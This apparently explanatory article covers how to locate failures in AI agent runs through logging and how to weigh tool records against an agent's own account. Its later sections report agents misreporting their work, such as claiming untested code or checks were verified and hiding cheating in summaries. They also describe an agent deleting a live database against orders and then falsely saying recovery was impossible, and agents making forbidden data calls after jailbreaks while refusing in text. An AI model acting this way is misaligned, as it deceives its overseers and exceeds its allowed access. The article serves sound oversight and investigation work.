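# Reading a failed AI agent run: finding the step where it went wrong, and weighing tool calls against the model's own account

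## What an agent run is and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it stops. Companies use agents to repair software, operate computers and handle customers' requests. A single run can last hundreds of steps with little human oversight. When a run fails or causes damage, an investigator has to work out where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the step that sent the run towards failure and, where several agents worked together, the agent responsible.

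Reading a failed agent run resembles debugging, in which a programmer reads the traces a program left behind. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, treat an agent's recorded steps as the counterpart of those traces and point out that many failures are visible nowhere else. Unlike an ordinary program's trace, an agent's record also includes prose in which a language model describes and justifies its own actions, and that prose may not match what happened.

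### The loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes how software can act on that text. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns a tool result. The model receives the tool's description and result, but not its code.

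One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read on this pass: its instructions, the user's request and the history of the run so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes. It often starts with stated reasoning, text that gives reasons for what it is about to do, and then writes either a tool call or a closing message.
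3. If there is a tool call, the software executes it.
4. The software adds the call and its result to the context and hands the longer context back to the model.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a message with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where every turn ends with a message even if the main product is a set of edited files. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping also includes reaching an output length limit and a refusal by the model, so a run that has stopped may not have finished.

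Step 4 is important when reading a failed run. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a mistake that enters the context stays there, and the model rereads it on every later pass as part of the established history. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to the annotations, the agents kept and reused an error in 74 of them.

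Engineers call the software around the model the harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it by four elements: the loop itself, the interface to the tools, the management of what enters and leaves the context, and some control over execution that does not depend on the model following instructions. (An evaluation harness is different software, which scores an agent from outside.) According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), an update to the harness can change the available tools, the handling of the context or the rule for stopping, and so change the agent's behaviour even though the model stays the same. An investigator who examines only the model may therefore miss the cause of a failure.

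### An invented example: the wrong refund

In this fictional case, a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The lamp is order 5120 and cost 40 euros. The shop's agent can look up customers and orders, save notes for itself, check the refund policy and issue refunds. Its instructions require it to confirm the item before issuing a refund. The run has six steps.

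| Step | What the model wrote | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | The customer's record |
| 2 | `list_orders` | 5120 (lamp, 40 euros) and 5102 (office chair, 400 euros) |
| 3 | `save_note`: "refund order 5102" | Note saved |
| 4 | `check_policy(5102)` | "eligible, office chair, 400" |
| 5 | `issue_refund(5102, 400)` | Success |
| 6 | Final report: the customer has a refund of 40 euros for the lamp | Nothing; the run ends |

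The shop has paid out 400 euros for a chair that nobody complained about, while the customer has received a message about 40 euros for a lamp. The two order numbers are the same except that their last two digits are swapped. Each tool worked as designed with the arguments it received.

### Who writes which record

A run's trajectory is its ordered sequence of steps, including the inputs, the model's text, the tool calls and the tool results. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is the environment's response. Annotators marked steps as correct or incorrect by judging the thought and the action, but not the observation, which the agent did not write.

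Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" for the same thing. It is safer to use "trajectory" for what happened and "trace" for the recording, because a recording can leave things out. For example, Bolin shows that the records Codex receives from OpenAI's servers contain the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. He also describes compaction, in which the harness replaces a context that has grown too long with a smaller list of items. The model then continues from this condensed version, so an investigator who has only the original messages does not know exactly what was in the model's context.

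A trace looks like one continuous document, but it has several writers.

**The model** writes the stated reasoning, the tool calls and the final report. All three are generated text, but they differ in how they affect events. The call `issue_refund(5102, 400)` triggered the payment, and different arguments would have led to a different payment. The shop's bank balance would be the same whatever sum the model wrote in the final report. The stated reasoning comes before the call and may or may not have guided it.

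**The harness** writes the execution log, a list of the calls it received, what it ran and what came back. In Codex, each tool call and its result share an identifier, so a reader can match them even in a long run. The harness can also write an answer that looks like an agent's. Wang and colleagues found this in Who&When, a public collection that includes 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of those runs, a content filter at the model provider shut down the coordinating agent, and in 25 of the 26 the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The collection's labels blame an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of these 25 runs. This finding rests on a plain text search of the raw logs rather than a model's annotations, so it is about as solid as anything in the study.

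**The tool** produces the tool result. The harness passes it on and stores it, and the model doesn't write any of it. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the developer a record of what ran and what came back, so the developer doesn't write the result either. A genuine result can also contain little information. For example, "Success" at step 5 means only that the payment tool accepted the request, because the tool had no access to the customer's complaint about a lamp.

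Step 3 is a mixed case because the model wrote the note and a tool confirmed that it was saved. With that confirmation and its place in the shop's storage, the note can look like an official record. The confirmation is good evidence that the model wrote "refund order 5102" at that point in the run, but it is no evidence that 5102 was the right order.

**The outside system** keeps its own records, such as the payment provider's ledger, the order database or a file store. Anthropic calls the final state of such systems the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the refund case, the outcome is an entry for 400 euros against order 5102, which would still exist if the shop had lost the agent's log.

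### How a failed run differs from a crashed program

When an ordinary program crashes, it usually throws an exception, an error signal that stops the program and identifies the line of code where it arose. The real mistake may be elsewhere, but the programmer has a place to start looking. An agent can go wrong without any such signal, which Huo and colleagues present as the main difference from traditional software. The refund run is an example, since all five tool calls returned normally.

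*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. One agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, and built the whole site in the wrong folder. No error appeared until step 23, when a command to save the work returned a message that the folder was not a repository.

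Sometimes an error message does appear, but the model treats it as ordinary content. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports on 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that he runs himself. In one, a logging bug stored a web server's error page where the system expected news items. The model read the page and wrote an industry analysis about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered this to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test passed. Ordinary software also fails silently, and Wu draws on research about those failures. He adds that a language model can turn the error into fluent, believable text, so the reader sees a normal report where a blank page might have raised suspicion. His study covers one system and includes only incidents that had a silent phase, so we can't infer from it how common such failures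 are. The failures he studied lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the output caught roughly 70% of them.

Failures are also harder to reproduce in an agent than in an ordinary program, where the same input will normally trigger the bug again. An agent can respond differently to the same input because the model picks its words partly at random. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by giving six models 19 tasks each and repeating every task ten times. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repetitions and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The closing messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

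These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. Yagubyan also found that differences in arguments did not predict failure. Most were harmless, such as a rephrased search query. But an investigator cannot assume that any particular difference is harmless. In the refund example, one argument with two digits swapped cost the shop 400 euros.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always take its most probable next word, but in practice some variation remains. *MemCode* (2026) reports running a 1,540-question memory test six times at temperature zero. The best and worst runs still differed by 13 questions, partly because of how the hosted service executes requests. Those questions were separate, whereas in a long task a small difference can grow. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which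 tests agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper's explanation is that runs split at decision points, such as which application to open first, and the early differences then compound. A successful second run therefore does not show that the first failure was a fluke or that anyone has fixed it.

The third difficulty is that the error often occurs many steps before it becomes visible. Zhao and colleagues had human annotators mark when each stage occurred in 1,184 failed runs. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7. The first visible sign came at around step 16, and the median run continued to step 27. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the error occurred after a median of 18% of the run and surfaced a median of 5.5 steps later, though the longest gap was 126 steps. The two studies used different definitions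 and kinds of task, and no human checked Wang and colleagues' annotations, but both place the origin early. The trail back to the error is even longer when several agents share a task. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* points out that one agent can pass an error to the next and so mask where it began.

Starting from the last step and looking for something odd does not help much. Rahman and colleagues found that in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the final step was correct when judged on its own. Even a passing grade is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. In one of their runs, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

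### Two questions

Anyone who investigates the refund has to determine which step was decisive, roughly the earliest wrong step whose correction would have saved the run. The number 5102 first appears instead of 5120 in the note at step 3. At step 4, the policy check added "office chair, 400" to the context, and the model continued. At step 5, the agent sent the refund without the confirmation that the instructions required. A failed run may not have a single turning point. Rahman and colleagues found none in about 43% of the failures they examined, where problems built up gradually.

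The investigator also has to decide which records to trust. The payment tool accepted a refund of 400 euros for one order, while the final report describes 40 euros for another. A stored note supports the wrong order number, and the model may have written a paragraph of reasoning before each call that makes the choice sound sensible. Some of these records come from the payment system and others from the model under investigation.

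## What a log must contain before a failure can be located

Suppose the shop's log of the refund run recorded only each tool's name, the time of each call and whether it succeeded. With the payment ledger and the customer's message, a reader could still tell that the agent had refunded the wrong order. But they couldn't trace the error to step 3, because without its arguments, a `save_note` call with the wrong order number looks the same as one with the right number.

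*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that the evidence a log needs depends on the question, so a longer log is not necessarily better. No later analysis can faithfully recover evidence that the system did not record.

### One run seen through several logs

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested this directly by showing language models the same runs with different parts of the log missing. (Telemetry is the data a running system sends out about itself.) Each run is a generated workflow in which an agent system has to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket, and check the result. The researchers planted faults that unfold like this:

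1. One component picks a reference that exists in the system but belongs to the wrong record.
2. The run carries on for some steps with no visible sign of trouble.
3. A later component looks up the reference and receives the wrong record.
4. A tool updates that record successfully.
5. A final check finds that the result differs from what the task required.

The refund run has much the same shape. 5102 is a real order number, and the payment tool worked correctly with it.

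The collection has 312 runs, 216 of them with a fault. The faulty runs come in pairs that share the task, the symptom and the ending but differ in where the wrong reference entered. The researchers planted each fault, so they know its origin for certain. In collections of natural failures, people have to judge where the fault began.

Five models read every run in six views and had to decide whether a fault had occurred and which step introduced it. Detection in the table is an F1 score, which combines the share of faults a model caught with the share of the faults it reported that were real. The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest.

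| View of the run | Detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| All values blanked out, events and links kept | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Metadata: events, statuses, links, tool names and arguments, but no tool results | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Structure only: event order, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Generic OpenTelemetry fields | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
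| Generic OpenInference fields | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |

With the full log, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the origin in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%, so a sufficient log does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. With the metadata view or either set of generic fields, every model detected faults almost perfectly but almost never located their origin. About 98% or 99% of the answers named the incorrect update itself rather than its origin. In the refund case, that would mean blaming step 5, where the money left the account, and missing the note at step 3.

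Zhu and Pu then removed one type of information at a time from 144 of the faulty runs. When they removed the record of which reference the component had chosen, accuracy on the origin step fell to zero for all five models. Nearly every answer instead named the later step that looked the reference up. They also removed provenance, the record of where a value came from. In this benchmark, it includes the registry that shows which record each reference belongs to. Without provenance, accuracy fell to between 9.0% and 66.0%, depending on the model.

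The zero is largely a product of the test's design. The researchers planted the fault in the same field they later removed. Without that field, the two runs in a pair are identical, so no reader could have named the right step in more than half of the cases on average. The generic OpenTelemetry and OpenInference views leave out the same field, which largely explains their poor scores too. A smaller test with a different type of fault gave the same pattern (GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92% to zero), but it also used matched runs.

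The benchmark also has a separate field for the chosen reference, which many real agents lack. In the refund run, the choice of 5102 appears in the arguments of an ordinary tool call, so a log with tool names and arguments could reveal step 3, even though the equivalent view failed in the benchmark. Four of the five models did as well or better without tool inputs and outputs, but another field still held the decisive choice in that test, so the result doesn't show that logs can leave them out.

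### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions fix the names of those fields. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* explains that without shared names, one team may write `prompt` where another writes `input.text`, and every tool that reads the logs has to translate. OpenInference is a related set of conventions for AI applications, covering model calls, retrieved documents and tool use.

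OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* divides the fields by how strongly it recommends them. The required and recommended ones include the type of operation, the model, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process), the reason the model stopped, the tool's name and the identifier of the call. Fields for the following are optional, and a developer has to switch them on:

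- the system instructions
- the messages sent to the model, including earlier tool calls and their results
- the messages the model returned
- the definitions of the available tools
- the arguments of each tool call
- the result of each tool call

With the default settings, the log of the refund run would show a series of model calls and five successful tool calls, but neither order number. If the shop switched on the optional fields, the same standard could record the customer's message, the list of orders, the note and the refund. Zhu and Pu's OpenTelemetry and OpenInference views use the same conservative selection of generic fields. Their result is a reason to be wary of logs that record only those fields, but it does not show a limit of either standard.

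OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now sends readers to a separate repository for these conventions. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, says that they are still in development and that recording content remains optional.

Some evidence has no obvious place in the log, even with every logging option switched on. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how fresh a stored memory was when the agent used it. An outdated memory read at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 18, and nothing in the log marks the memory as outdated.

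### When the evidence fits several causes

If a log fits two different origins of a failure, the correct answer is that the origin cannot be determined from the log. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would give that answer. They took pairs of runs with different origins and removed fields until the model received identical text for both. They told the models to withhold an answer if the evidence did not single out one origin, and counted any named origin as an error, even if it happened to be right.

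When the researchers stripped the logs down to very few fields, no model named a cause. When they instead kept as many fields as they could while the two runs still looked identical, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a cause every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. These fuller logs were no more useful than the stripped ones for telling the two origins apart. The models seem to have reacted to how complete a log looked, which is a poor guide to whether it contains the answer.

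A prompt that asked the models to eliminate rival explanations before answering helped three of the five. Claude Opus 5 stopped naming unsupported causes, and the rate at which models named them fell to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still answered every time. On a fresh set of runs, the prompt helped every model except Qwen 3.7 Max. However, with the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol also withheld an answer more often when the log did identify the origin, in 34.0% of those cases, up from 24.3%.

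Human investigators can make the same mistake. If the shop's log lacks arguments and results, at least three accounts of the refund fit it. The model may have copied the wrong number into the note. It may have copied the right number and misread it at step 4. Or the order database may have listed the lamp under 5102, in which case the agent made no mistake in choosing the order. A useful report would list all three accounts, along with the missing records that would decide between them, which are the result of step 2 and the arguments of step 3.

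### The input of each model call

Planted faults are tidy, so it matters whether natural failures show a similar pattern. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three agent systems on public test tasks and collected 220 failed runs, which they released as a benchmark called TraceElephant. Magentic-One uses a fixed team of agents, Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. A small program placed between the agents and the language model recorded every request and response. Experts then labelled the decisive step in each run.

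The main tests used GPT-4o, an older model, working as an agent that could open any step of the log and look at it in detail. The researchers also told it the correct result of the task, such as the right answer or the outcome of the software tests. They then removed parts of the log:

| What the log contained | Step accuracy | Accuracy in naming the responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.30 | 0.66 |
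| No metadata (task, configuration and design of the system) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| No inputs to the model calls | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Outputs only | 0.17 | 0.54 |

With the full log, identification of the failed step was 76% more accurate in relative terms than with a log of outputs only, and identification of the responsible agent was 22% more accurate. An investigator can often guess which agent was at fault from the roles in the system, but needs more context to find the exact step.

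Losing the inputs did more harm than losing the metadata. According to Chen and colleagues, an investigator needs the exact input of each model call more than the reasoning text. That input includes the agent's instructions, the history it could see and anything the harness inserted. The outputs show the order in which the agents wrote, but not what information each agent had. The researchers did not test removing reasoning text on its own, so they cannot directly compare the two types of evidence. But accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.19 even though the outputs, including any reasoning in them, were still available.

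In the refund run, the input to step 3 would show whether the model had the correct list of orders in its context when it wrote the note. If it did, the model miscopied the number. If the harness had already cut the list to save space, the model wrote the number without its source, and the shop should repair the harness. The note reads "refund order 5102" in both cases, and even confident reasoning written beside it would not show which one happened.

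Who&When, the earlier collection of failed runs, records outputs without these inputs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 of its cases and estimated that developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of them from the outputs alone. The estimate is based on their own reading of the cases, and they made it while introducing a rival benchmark, but their output-only scores are close to those published for Who&When with the same model.

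Letting the method re-run the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than recording inputs gave. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of a run and 52% when it was in the last third.

Failures are still hard to locate with newer models. Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the TraceElephant runs, and step accuracy was between 9.6% and 24.3%, falling to zero when all content was blanked out. They had shortened each request to 3,000 characters by cutting the middle, which may have removed some of the inputs that Chen and colleagues found useful, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 97.2% on planted faults and 24.3% on natural ones suggests that generated runs are much easier to read than real ones.

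### What to log at each step

No study has tested the list below as a set. Each item is included because an experiment supports it or because the person investigating the refund would need it.

- **Identifiers for the run, the step and the call, and the name of the component that acted.** Zhu and Pu tested a log that held the chosen reference, its provenance and the final check. Adding identities raised step accuracy from between 5.6% and 61.8% to between 86.1% and 100%.
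- **The exact input to the model**, including instructions, tool definitions and history. If the harness shortened the history, the log needs the version that the model received. This is the evidence whose loss cost the most in TraceElephant.
- **The model, its settings and the version of the harness.** Much of this needs recording only once per run unless it changes. Step accuracy in TraceElephant fell from 0.30 to 0.23 without metadata of this type.
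- **The model's complete output, with the arguments of every tool call word for word.** Kim and Lee (2026), in *BTS-AgentBench*, studied agents that answer questions about sensor data from buildings. In 1,103 runs the agent had checked the quality of the data over some period, and not one final answer gave the exact start and end of that period as the tool call did. In one run the agent passed the check on its final answer although it had queried the wrong sensor, much as the refund agent used the wrong order.
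- **The call as the harness executed it.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted faults in the software around the agents, including one that redirected a call to a different tool. If the log has only one version of the call, an investigator cannot tell whether the model or the software chose the wrong tool.
- **The full tool result or error message.** In the refund run, the result of step 2 shows that 5120 was the lamp. The result of step 4 shows that the model received the words "office chair" before it paid.
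- **The source of any value that determines what the step acts on, and how old that source is.** If the note had pointed back to a row in the order list, the investigator could have seen at once that the row described a chair.
- **Start time, duration and status.** Zhang and colleagues also delayed some tool responses by about 15 seconds. A delay like that leaves the content of the response unchanged, so only the timing reveals it.
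- **Checks and approvals, with their verdicts.** Unless the log normally records confirmations, the absence of the required one before step 5 proves nothing. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logging systems record permissions less often than inputs and outputs.
- **The affected record before and after the action.** For step 5 this is the entry in the payment ledger.

### The costs of a full log

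Logging every input in full takes a lot of space, because each new prompt repeats the earlier ones. If every step adds 5,000 characters, a run of 100 steps produces about 25 million characters of input, of which only 500,000 are new. The harness can instead store each piece once and refer to it afterwards, but it must also log each time it shortens or rewrites the history, or nobody can reconstruct what the model received. Outputs can also be large. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a trace of about 100 spans in which one span has 13,802 characters.

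Privacy is the other reason OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default. The log of a refund contains the customer's name, purchases and complaint, which the engineers who monitor the system's speed don't need to read. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and keeping only references to it in the spans. The shop can then let only the people who investigate incidents read the content.

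Passwords and access keys can enter the log even if nobody types them into a prompt. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a command that listed a computer's running programs and printed a secret key along with them. The key then stayed in the agent's context as part of the tool result. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 add-ons for agents and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found to debug logging.

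Redacting everything sensitive could destroy the evidence of a failure. If a filter replaced both 5120 and 5102 with "ORDER NUMBER", the log would no longer show the mistake in the refund run. Xia and Park replace private details such as file paths with labelled placeholders that stay the same throughout a session, and swap secrets for invented values in the same format. They tested this on text sent to model providers. Agents completed between 89.5% and 100% of the tasks with these substitutes, against 2.5% with generic redaction. Consistent placeholders should also help in incident logs, although the test did not cover them. With "ORDER 1" and "ORDER 2" in place of the numbers, an investigator could still see the switch. However, the placeholders change from one session to the next, which would make it harder to compare two runs.

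Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that future systems could record more detail when they detect suspicious behaviour. This would save space, but the detailed recording would often start too late. Zhao and colleagues found in their terminal runs that the decisive error tends to come well before the first visible sign. A company could instead keep the full content of every run and delete it after a set period. That period would have to be long enough to catch silent failures like those in Wu's assistant, which can last for weeks.

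## Tool records against the agent's account of what it did

At step 5, the refund agent paid out 400 euros for a chair. At step 6, it told the customer it had refunded 40 euros for a lamp. For claims of fact such as "I refunded 40 euros" or "I ran the tests", the tool record is usually more reliable than the agent's account, although tool records can mislead too.

### Why a tool call outranks prose

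The call at step 5 triggered the payment, and the final report had no effect on the money. The harness logs the call when it runs it, but the model writes its final report at the end, when the harness may have shortened the model's context. An investigator can also check the log against the call's effects in places the model doesn't write to directly, such as a payment ledger.

This advantage applies to the fact that the agent made a call, but not to everything it wrote in the call. As with the note at step 3, the log proves that the agent saved certain words, not that they are true. The same is true of progress notes, ticket comments and the messages that programmers attach to code changes, even when the agent writes them through a tool.

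### The order of evidence

When records conflict about what happened, this order is a reasonable starting point. It is based on who writes each record, when, and what depends on it.

| Record | In the refund run | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State of the outside system | Ledger entry: 400 euros against order 5102 | This is the effect itself, and the model does not write the ledger |
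| 2. Tool result | "Success" | The tool produced it after receiving the call, but it covers only what the tool could observe |
| 3. Executed call with its arguments | `issue_refund(5102, 400)` | This is the exact request, but a request may fail |
| 4. Stated reasoning | Any text the model wrote before the call | The model wrote it close to the action, but may have left things out or made them up |
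| 5. Final report | 40 euros for the lamp | The model wrote it last, and nothing forces it to match the calls |

The records also contain different information, so a lower-ranked one can be more useful than a higher-ranked one. For example, the ledger proves that the shop paid 400 euros, but the tool call shows which step of the run caused the payment.

The order of the last two is the least certain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found some support for this order in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Forkast, the model's summaries for users often played down or left out its cheating, while its reasoning described the same strategies as cheating.

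OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that in some tests with broken tools, the model's reasoning correctly noted that the tools were unavailable and sometimes included a plan to disclose this. The final response could still present unverified work as completed. The reasoning was therefore good evidence of whether the tools worked, but not of what the model would tell the user.

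### Checking the refund report claim by claim

The easiest way to check an agent's final report is to split it into separate claims. For each claim, the investigator identifies the tool call that must exist if the claim is true, then checks the call's arguments, its result and the state of the outside system.

The agent's message at step 6 claims that the customer has a refund, that it is for 40 euros, and that it is for the lamp. The first claim is true, since the log has an `issue_refund` call that returned success and the ledger has a matching entry. The other two are false. The call's arguments are 400 and 5102, and the result of step 2 identifies 5102 as the office chair.

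Before calling the message false, a reviewer also needs to check whether the agent issued a second refund, for 40 euros against order 5120, and reported only that one. Neither the log nor the ledger shows such a refund.

The final report is still the best evidence of what the agent told the customer, which the shop now has to correct. The lamp and the 40 euros in the report match the customer's request and the order list, but not the results of steps 4 and 5. Perhaps the model wrote the report from the original request and ignored the later results, but the report alone can't establish that.

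### Reports of work that never took place

The simplest kind of false report describes an action that has no matching tool call in the log. The AI research group Transluce described many of these in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The version of OpenAI's o3 that it tested had no tool for running code, but the model claimed to have run Python programs and defended these false claims when questioned. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on its own laptop.

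Much stronger models still do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a case in which the model reported a security problem based on a test it had not run. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of that document, the model opened a session to investigate a possible mix-up between stored credentials but did nothing in it. It then wrote in a test report that one customer's requests could log in with another customer's credentials. When the user objected, the model confirmed that the session had "zero events".

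In another case from the same document, the model edited a workflow for reporting revenue and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". It had run several checks, including a type check and a simulation, but never the workflow itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. An investigator would find those checks in the log, but would still have to determine whether they covered what the agent claimed.

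Anthropic found these cases by having Claude screen 886 sessions of everyday use by its own staff. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, the screening found 16 occasions when the model claimed that work was done or verified when it wasn't, and 41 when it stated an unverified guess as fact. The true numbers may be higher because the screening may have missed some cases.

A matching call may not be enough to confirm a claim either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol changed an internal research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified". When challenged, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer to the result instead of calculating it from the integral. A log entry showing that the script ran without errors would have seemed to support the draft, and only reading the script could show that the claim was false.

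Agents' false accounts often involve a missing or broken tool. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that met obstacles, such as an unavailable download tool, and then hid the failure or claimed to have completed operations they had not performed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is broken. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In a wider test of false reports about coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times as high as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so these ratios are weak evidence of how often either model misreports ordinary work.

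Anthropic's figures also show progress. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But false reports are probably more common in failed runs, given the tests with broken tools. If so, a low overall rate is little reason to trust an agent's report of a failed run.

### The Replit database

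An agent can also make false claims about what is still possible, and believing them can make the damage worse. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin said the agent deleted his live database despite his order to freeze all code changes (SFist, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes.

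Lemkin then asked about recovery. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent said it had destroyed all versions of the database, so rolling back to an earlier state was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts the data still existed, and the agent was wrong to say it couldn't be restored.

Testing the claim directly was better than studying the agent's explanation. An investigator would need the tool log to find out how the agent arrived at the claim. If the agent had looked for backups and received an empty list, the fault might lie in the tool. If it had never looked, it had no basis for its answer. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options.

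Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up the incident with fabricated reports and user data. The press evidence for this is his own account, so it is weaker than the evidence for the deletion. According to SFist, his screenshots show the agent admitting that it had "panicked", but this is still the model's own account, written after the event. The log can confirm the deletion, but no tool record could confirm that the system experienced anything like panic.

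### Refusals in the text and forbidden calls in the log

An agent may also refuse a request in words after carrying it out with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models acted as agents in six regulated fields, such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They had simulated tools and were asked for data they were not allowed to retrieve. Most of these requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

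Each request came with one of three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the agent to check that an action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools. The researchers also varied whether the request named the tool and whether a control layer monitored or blocked the calls. They had 17,420 usable runs, including repetitions and harmless control requests.

Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden. A text-matching program checked whether the final message was a safe refusal, one that contained none of the personal data planted in the tools. A run counted as a "GAP" case if it had both a forbidden call and a safe refusal.

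With the safety prompt, there were still 219 of these cases, about 5% of the runs with forbidden requests under that prompt. All six models had some. In 167 of the 219, the agent made exactly one forbidden call.

For someone reading a log, the more useful figure is how often a refusal accompanied a forbidden call:

| System prompt | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged tool use | 7.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79.3% (GPT-5.2) |
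| Urged caution | 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 31.3% (DeepSeek V3.2) |

GPT-5.2 gave a safe refusal in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79.3%) it had attempted a forbidden call. In some other runs, it wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text in place of sensitive details such as dates of birth, but put the real values in the arguments of the tool call.

Some models acknowledged a risk and then acted anyway. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four secrets from a live system, including a database password, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. A keyword search classified 222 of the model's 254 unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway. Nobody checked how reliable that search was, so the proportion is rough.

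The refusals were not necessarily lies, because the final message comes after the tool calls. A model may have retrieved the data, recognised it as sensitive and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count these runs because, in a real system, the query itself would already be a violation. The requests were hostile and the tools returned everything regardless of permissions, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Even in the harmless control runs, the rules flagged 3.8% of cases, and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. A refusal in the final message is no evidence that the agent left the data alone, so the investigator has to check the record for the tool call.

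### When the tool records mislead

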